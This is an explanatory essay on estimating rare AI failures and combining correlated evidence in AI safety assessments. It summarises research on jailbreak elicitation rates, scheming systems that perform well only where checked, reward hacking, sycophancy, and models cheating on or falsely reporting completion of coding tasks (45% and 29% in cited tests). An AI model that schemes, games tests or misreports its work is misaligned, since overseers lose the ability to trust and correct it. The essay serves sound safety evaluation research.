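Irregular also argues that anyone who reports an unsolved challenge should say how much they spent on it, because giving up after $2 is very different from giving up after $10,000. By the rule of three, the success rate after n failures is below 3/n with 95% confidence, so the expected cost of a success is above one third of the total spent. This lower bound is about $3,300 after spending $10,000 without success, and 67 cents after spending $2.

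These figures hold only for the conditions of the test. Irregular notes that prices fall, that skilled attackers may spend less than evaluators do, and that a failed attack can alert the defenders and close the route. Cost per success is also useful only to people who can recognise a success. A system that finds the right diagnosis once in 60 tries may cost very little per success, but a physician can't use it without a way to tell which diagnosis is right.

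### Extrapolating from near misses

Another way to estimate a rare rate is to look at how close the system came to the event. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this for harmful answers from language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still have a small probability of answering it, which they call the query's elicitation probability, p. They found that the highest values of p in a set of queries grow in a regular way as the set gets larger.

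Their method works as follows:

1. Measure p for each query in a test set.
2. Convert it to a score, −ln(−ln p), which is higher for riskier queries.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to the number of queries expected in real use.

On this line, −ln p falls by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 typically has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³). The size of the exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3, so it should fall by a quarter again to 2.25 for 10,000 queries, and then to about 1.69 for 100,000. The probabilities would then be about 1 in 180 and 1 in 50.

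Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over a wider range of sample sizes, forecasts for the single riskiest query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries was too low 72% of the time.

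An error of a factor of ten is large for most purposes, but a developer can sometimes still tell whether to expect a failure once a week or once a century. The experiments have other limits. Most of them measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same information. The line depends on only ten queries, so it can change a lot from one test set to another. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000 and assumed that people would ask the same kinds of questions after release. If the worst failures come from a kind of question that the test set lacks, the near misses provide no evidence of them.

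To check how much a small test can miss, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked five fairly small models each of 313 harmful questions 10,000 times. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the questions when it produced only its most likely answer. With 10,000 random answers per question, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them.

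An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and even rare mistakes add up over so many answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of questions, even if the model never gave a harmful one. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, so the 74% could be too high. But a constant rate of false alarms can't explain the whole pattern, because one of the other models reached only 18%.

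The team also estimated these rates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples using importance sampling, the method described earlier for simulated failures. They made harmful answers common by altering each model's activations, which requires access to the model's internals.

Such methods can fail without warning when an event is extremely rare. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in very small models. Methods that search for inputs causing the output often found none and returned an estimate of zero. A method that recombines parts of the model's activations avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Which method did best depended on how heavily the score penalised underestimates. For a catastrophic failure, an estimate that is somewhat too high is usually safer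 than a zero returned because the search found nothing.

### The best of many attempts

Every interval in this section assumes that the evaluator decided which trials to count before seeing the results, but announcements about AI systems often concern the best of many attempts, models or research projects. Evaluators can correct for this by including everything that was tried in the data.

Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a system 100 times each and chooses one that never failed. The rule of three would put its failure rate below 3%. But if every version fails 3% of the time, each has a 4.8% chance of passing all 100 tests, and there is a 62% chance that at least one of the 20 will.

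To allow for the search, the developer can divide the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of versions, which gives 0.25%. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.0025 gives 5.8%, so the developer can claim a failure rate below 5.8% instead of 3%. This method, called the Bonferroni correction, works even if the versions' results are correlated. Alternatively, the developer can test the chosen version another 100 times. If it doesn't fail, the rule of three applies to the new runs, because nobody used them to choose the version.

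Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful question 25 times and found that this could change the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate rose from about one in eight million to 28% for the most harmful version. The highest of 25 estimates is likely to be partly luck. As a fresh check, the team sampled answers directly from the rewordings with the highest estimates, and harmful answers did appear after fewer samples.

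Selecting failures has the opposite effect. After the small coding agent had failed 83 tasks in all eight runs, two modified versions of it solved seven of them at least once, in 10 of 664 runs. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* attributes these successes to chance, because the 83 would include some tasks that the original agent can occasionally solve. Showing an improvement would also require running the original agent eight more times on the same tasks.

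Selection among published claims is harder to correct, because outsiders seldom know how many attempts went unpublished. Suppose 100 teams each test a worthless method of predicting earthquakes, and each has a 5% chance of a striking success. About five will succeed, and if only those teams publish, readers will see no failures. Teams could prevent this by publicly registering each test before they run it. When they haven't, even a rough count of attempts helps. For example, OpenAI said it gave its model about 4,000 mathematical problems, so readers can compare the published results with the number of problems tried.

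The number of attempts behind a success matters less when someone can check the success itself. If a system finds a valid proof on its thousandth attempt, the conjecture is proved, although the system can't be relied on to prove the next one. If it makes a thousand different forecasts and its developer publishes only the one that came true, the success is no evidence that it can forecast.

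## Combining evidence when the real task cannot be tried

Some tasks can't be tried even once before the attempt that counts. For example, the most direct way to test whether a new AI system is safe to release would be to put it where it could do serious harm and see what it does. But if the system failed, the test would cause the disaster it was meant to prevent.

When developers cannot try a system on the real task, they collect indirect evidence. They can watch how the system behaves in simulations, examine its internal activity and run experiments on weaker systems. Somebody then has to combine the results into one judgement. AI systems already do some of this research, so that person may also have to decide how far to trust the AI that did it.

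### Judging the work and judging its source

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), distinguishes output-focused from process-focused evaluation. An output-focused evaluation of a string theory textbook would involve reading it and checking its claims, while a process-focused one would consider the authors' reputation and the peer review. "Process" here means whoever or whatever produced the work, so checking a proof step by step still counts as evaluating the output.

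Most real judgements mix the two. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a murder suspect named Bob gives a detailed alibi. The investigator believes him partly because the alibi is consistent and partly because Bob seems unlikely to be able to invent it. Suppose an innocent man would give an alibi this good 60% of the time and an ordinary liar 6% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 10 in favour of innocence. If Bob were a brilliant liar who could also do it 60% of the time, the ratio would be 1 and the alibi would not be evidence either way.

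Judging the output has the advantage that the evaluator doesn't need to trust its author. Carlsmith lists three ways in which it can fail with AI systems:

- Sycophancy: the system produces work that plays to the evaluator's biases.
- Reward hacking: the system cheats on the test, as some of the automated researchers described earlier did.
- Cluelessness: the evaluator can't tell what to make of the work.

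AI assistants can help people evaluate work by splitting it into smaller pieces or by debating its merits in front of a human judge. Carlsmith is unsure how much this will help. He doubts that a large team of average online workers could evaluate new string theory research, even with such assistance.

Judging the source means asking whether a system that does well on work people can check will also do well on work they can't. Suppose people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. They could train a system on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on level 3. But the test covers only one increase in difficulty, and the next may be different. The test also fails if the system is scheming, meaning it secretly pursues its own goal. A scheming system could do good work at level 2 because people can check it there.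 Tools that reveal what a system is trying to do would help, but current ones are limited.

### Carlsmith's qualified optimism

Carlsmith applies this distinction to alignment research, the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend and check that they do. He thinks people have a good record of evaluating research when experiments or mathematics can settle disputes, as in physics and biology. Much alignment research is of this kind, so he expects that people can evaluate it about as well when AI systems do it. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to learn how to evaluate AI systems' research in fields such as medicine, and their methods might carry over to alignment.

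He also thinks empirical research could help people evaluate the rest. If AI systems could run reliable experiments, researchers could use them to test many ways of supervising AI work and detecting scheming.

Carlsmith's optimism has limits. A company whose training run fails because of bad research can try again, but one that releases a dangerous system because of a flawed safety assessment may not be able to. Solutions from other fields may also come too late. And some alignment research is what he calls conceptual, meaning that people can evaluate it only by thinking and arguing about it. He counts philosophy and futurism as conceptual too, and thinks people have a much weaker record there. Even if every study is an experiment, combining the results into a case that a system is safe is partly conceptual work.

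One critic replied that ordinary science depends on conceptual insight too. For example, two experiments on how long the brain takes to reabsorb a chemical signal might repeatedly give different results, 1 millisecond and 10. The reason might be that one of them instead measured how long the chemical took to leave the gap between two cells. Carlsmith answered that experiments could test this explanation once somebody suggested it. It is harder to answer the critic's further objection that no experiment can confirm an AI system is right when it reviews a study and reports that nothing is missing.

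### How sound studies can add up to a false assurance

Carlsmith is most confident about individual experiments and less confident about combining them. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, are especially worried about combining them. They work at AISI, and they consider a plan in which each generation of AI systems does the research that people use to decide whether the next generation is safe. The result is an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system isn't scheming. They assume that the AI researchers aren't scheming either, and argue that the assessment could still be confidently wrong:

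1. Nobody can safely measure what matters, which is how the system will behave when it has the chance to do serious harm. Researchers have to measure proxies, such as its honesty in tests.
2. Somebody has to judge how much each proxy reveals about the real question. This judgement has no clear standard of correctness, and people make it badly in systematic ways.
3. Some studies will therefore contain errors that reviewers miss. Training AI researchers on human approval doesn't remove these errors, because reviewers approve of work whose errors they can't see.
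4. Even sound studies leave some uncertainty, and they tend to be wrong together. They share assumptions and methods, their AI authors share training data, and their reviewers share biases.
5. Anyone who combines the studies as if they were independent will be too confident, even if no single study is at fault.
6. In most sciences, later results expose such mistakes. Here, the mistake may come to light only after the developer has released a dangerous system.

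Ten studies might each suggest that a system is safe, but all assume the same theory of how AI systems behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong.

The last premise seems the most open to dispute. A flawed system might cause small, recoverable failures that developers could learn from before it caused a large one. But this would not help with a system that behaves badly only when it has a good chance of succeeding.

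### Three studies with one shared assumption

The effect of a shared assumption is easy to calculate. Suppose three studies each conclude that a system is safe. Each would pass an unsafe system 10% of the time, and would always pass a safe one. If their errors are independent, the probability that all three would pass an unsafe system is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or once in 1,000.

Now suppose that half of each study's error comes from one shared assumption, such as that the system behaves in tests as it will after release. The assumption fails 5% of the time, and when it does, all three studies are wrong. When it holds, each study still has a separate probability p of being wrong. Since each study is wrong 10% of the time overall,

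0.05 + 0.95p = 0.10, so p ≈ 0.0526

The probability that all three are wrong is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526³ ≈ 0.0501

or about once in 20. An evaluator who began at even odds should put the probability that the system is unsafe at 4.8%, but would put it at 0.1% after wrongly assuming independence.

More studies of the same kind hardly help:

| Number of studies | All wrong, if independent | All wrong, with the shared assumption |
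|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 19 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 20 |

Each study is wrong 10% of the time in both columns, so an evaluator could measure every study's error rate correctly and still misjudge how often the combination is wrong by a factor of 50 or more. The cause is the same as with repeated trials of one system on one day, except that here the studies share an assumption.

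### Why AI researchers might make this worse

Human researchers share assumptions too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect more trouble from AI researchers:

- Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they don't.
- AI systems make mistakes that people wouldn't make and so may not look for. An AI researcher might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the system it is testing what the test is for.
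- Copies of one model have the same training, so their mistakes may be more alike than those of different people.
- AI systems can produce far more studies, which gives reviewers less time for each and makes hidden connections harder to find.
- The best arguments about very advanced systems may be ones that people can't follow.

Bowkis and colleagues also cite the developers' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time when a coding task was impossible, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show that current systems may hide failure, but not that reviewers would miss it. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are easy to catch at present. The concern about arguments people can't follow applies to future systems. Researchers can already measure whether models make the same mistakes, and the results described below support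 the concern that they do.

### Remedies and replies

One of the two main remedies Bowkis and colleagues consider is to train AI systems that do research on related tasks with answers people can check, and hope that the skill carries over to tasks they can't check. For example, a system could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and then design better ones. But nobody can measure how well the skill carries over without being able to judge the new designs. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, predicting their results may teach the system the wrong thing.

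The other remedy is to break a hard judgement into easier ones. Some parts will still need judgement, such as deciding how relevant an experiment on one model is to another. The separate judgements also have to be combined. In a debate between AI systems, the judge can treat a claim as a series of deductions and look for a faulty step. But a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another in complicated ways, and existing methods don't handle this well.

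One suggestion is to use Bayesian belief networks, a technique from safety engineering that maps how pieces of evidence depend on one another. A network would make known connections explicit, but it couldn't include an assumption that nobody had noticed. Another suggestion is to have an AI system condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people can check thoroughly.

Some readers have replied that the paper overemphasizes the risk of overconfidence. They expect people to know that AI research contains hidden errors and to discount it, so the main harm will be wasted effort. Millions of AI-written studies might persuade people no more than thousands of human-written ones.

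People will probably discount such work, but discounting each study separately isn't enough. If an evaluator lets each favourable study multiply the odds of safety by only 1.5, ten of them will still multiply the odds by about 58. In the worked example, no number of favourable studies could justify a factor above 20, because there is a 5% chance that they would all pass an unsafe system.

Another reply is that part of the problem is easier than Bowkis and colleagues suggest. Engineers who test physical machines can list the situations that matter, measure how many of them the tests cover, and turn each new failure into a routine check. This can improve individual pieces of evidence but, as the engineer who made the point acknowledged, it does not show how to combine evidence that shares an assumption.

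A third reader thought the paper didn't go far enough, and gave the example of mortgage-backed investments before 2008. Analysts allowed for correlations between the loans, but estimated them from a period when house prices had only risen. Their calculations were sound for that data, but failed when prices fell. Better ways of combining evidence would not have helped, because the data contained no example of the condition that made the loans fail together.

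### Programs that failed together

Engineers tried to get reliability from independent errors long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority output. If three versions each fail independently on one input in 1,000, at least two will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

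Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether errors in separately written programs are independent. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 trial inputs, and Knight and Leveson then ran all the versions on a million more. The versions were individually very reliable, but two or more of them failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

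*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. The study used 23 models, five kinds of agent software and three programming languages. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 trial inputs. On a million further inputs, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected from independent errors. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

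Redundancy still helped. On average, a single program failed on 387 inputs and a majority vote of three failed on 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 had no failures. But if the programs had failed independently at the same average rate, a vote of three would have averaged less than one failure in the million inputs.

Ron and colleagues could measure this dependence because the programs failed often enough to compare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for systems that must almost never fail. Suppose two programs each fail once in 100,000 runs. If their failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10 billion runs. By the rule of three, confirming this rate would take about 30 billion runs without a joint failure.

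### Language models that share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some agreement is natural, since some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But more accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had made them.

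A model that grades others will pass a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the answer key for the rest. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. According to Kim and colleagues, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also examined graders' bias towards similar models, and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

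Panels of graders have the same problem:

- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. By the formula for effective sample size, the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, where independence would predict fewer than one.
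- Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent graders would.
- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

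The correlation between any two studies in the worked example is 0.47, so the assumption that half of each study's error is shared is mild compared with what Hossain and colleagues measured for those three graders.

Even unanimous agreement among models can be weak evidence that their answer is right. The nine models Kohli tested agreed on 319 questions and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%, whereas equally accurate models with independent errors would have been right 99.99% of the time. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included questions on which people disagreed, so a few of the models' errors may be defensible. However, adjusting for how much people disagreed explained only a small part of the shortfall.

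### Evidence that fails for different reasons

In the worked example, adding a fourth study that doesn't rely on the shared assumption would help more than adding any number of studies that do. If the fourth study is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the probability that all four are wrong falls from 1 in 20 to 1 in 200. Even a poor study, wrong 30% of the time, would lower it to about 1 in 66.

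Hossain and colleagues found something similar with graders. Choosing leading models from different companies made little difference, since their errors had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Google models. But the correlation between a leading model and a small open-weight one was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the panel's effective size from 1.9 to 3.8.

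Independent errors help little if a grader is inaccurate, though; a coin flip's errors are independent of every grader's, but it adds no information. The small models were right only about two thirds of the time, and on one dataset the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three best models alone. On another dataset, the mixed panel did best. For a safety assessment, a developer could combine tests of behaviour with evidence from the system's internal activity and limits on what the system can do if it misbehaves. The behaviour tests could fail because the system recognises that it is being tested, but a limit on its access to other computers would still hold.

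### Independent teams

Using separate teams helps less than it seems to. Knight and Leveson's students worked separately, yet their programs still failed on the same inputs, and the results with AI agents suggest that a shared specification was a large part of the reason. Teams that assess a system's safety should therefore each decide what to measure, because if they all start from the same question, any mistake in it will affect all their results.

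The three studies of record-breaking weather described earlier show the benefit of using different scores. If all three teams had used the first study's main score, their results might have agreed.

People may also share fewer mistakes than models do. In Kohli, human annotators had an effective number of votes of 5.8 on the questions where the nine models had 2.2. However, the annotators' majority vote defined the right answers, so they could never all be wrong, and the comparison is biased in their favor.

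### Planted errors

An evaluator can estimate what share of errors reviewers catch by planting errors in some of the studies they read. Suppose reviewers find 18 of 20 planted errors, and also 9 genuine ones. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, there were probably about 10, so about one remains. With only 20 planted errors, the 95% interval for the share that reviewers catch runs from 68% to 99%, so anywhere from zero to about four genuine errors could remain.

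Planted errors can also show whether reviewers miss the same things. If two reviewers each miss 10 of 50 planted errors, and their misses are independent, about 2 errors should get past both of them. If 8 get past both, the second reviewer catches only 2 of the 10 that the first one missed.

Bowkis and colleagues propose a contest of this kind, in which one team has an AI system hide errors in a set of research papers and another team uses AI to help find them. They report no results yet. The method's main weakness is that it tests only for errors that people, or the AI systems they instruct, think to plant, so a high score would be weak evidence that the second team could find other kinds of mistakes.

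The closest existing evidence comes from graders. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring graders' shared mistakes on a small set of examples with trusted answers. The estimate was fairly robust, as deliberately corrupting up to 10% of those answers changed the correlation between graders' mistakes only from 0.21 to 0.23. This gives the evaluator a more realistic estimate of how much the graders' agreement is worth, but it doesn't remove the correlation. Kohli found that established ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and one whose graders made independent mistakes, even with access to the right answers.

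### Predictions fixed in advance

Writing down predictions beforehand is as useful for a body of research as it is for altered cases.

Hossain and colleagues did this for their own hypothesis, that graders from the same model family, or with the same instruction style, would share more errors. On their main dataset, instruction style made no difference, and graders from the same family shared slightly fewer errors than graders from different families. On a second dataset, the prediction about families held. If they had been free to choose a hypothesis afterwards, they could have reported only the second result, and readers might have concluded that using different model families solves the problem.

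Completed research is another source of predictions. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving AI researchers the records of a project that finished after their training data ended, then comparing their conclusions with the project's results. The AIs can't have remembered the answer, and the evaluator can count how often they were overconfident.

Before a release, a developer could state what results it expects from each study if the system is safe, and which results would delay the release. These predictions can expose a mistaken assumption only if the assumption affects one of the planned studies. For example, if a system behaves well in every test and badly only after release, the test results will match all the predictions for a safe system.
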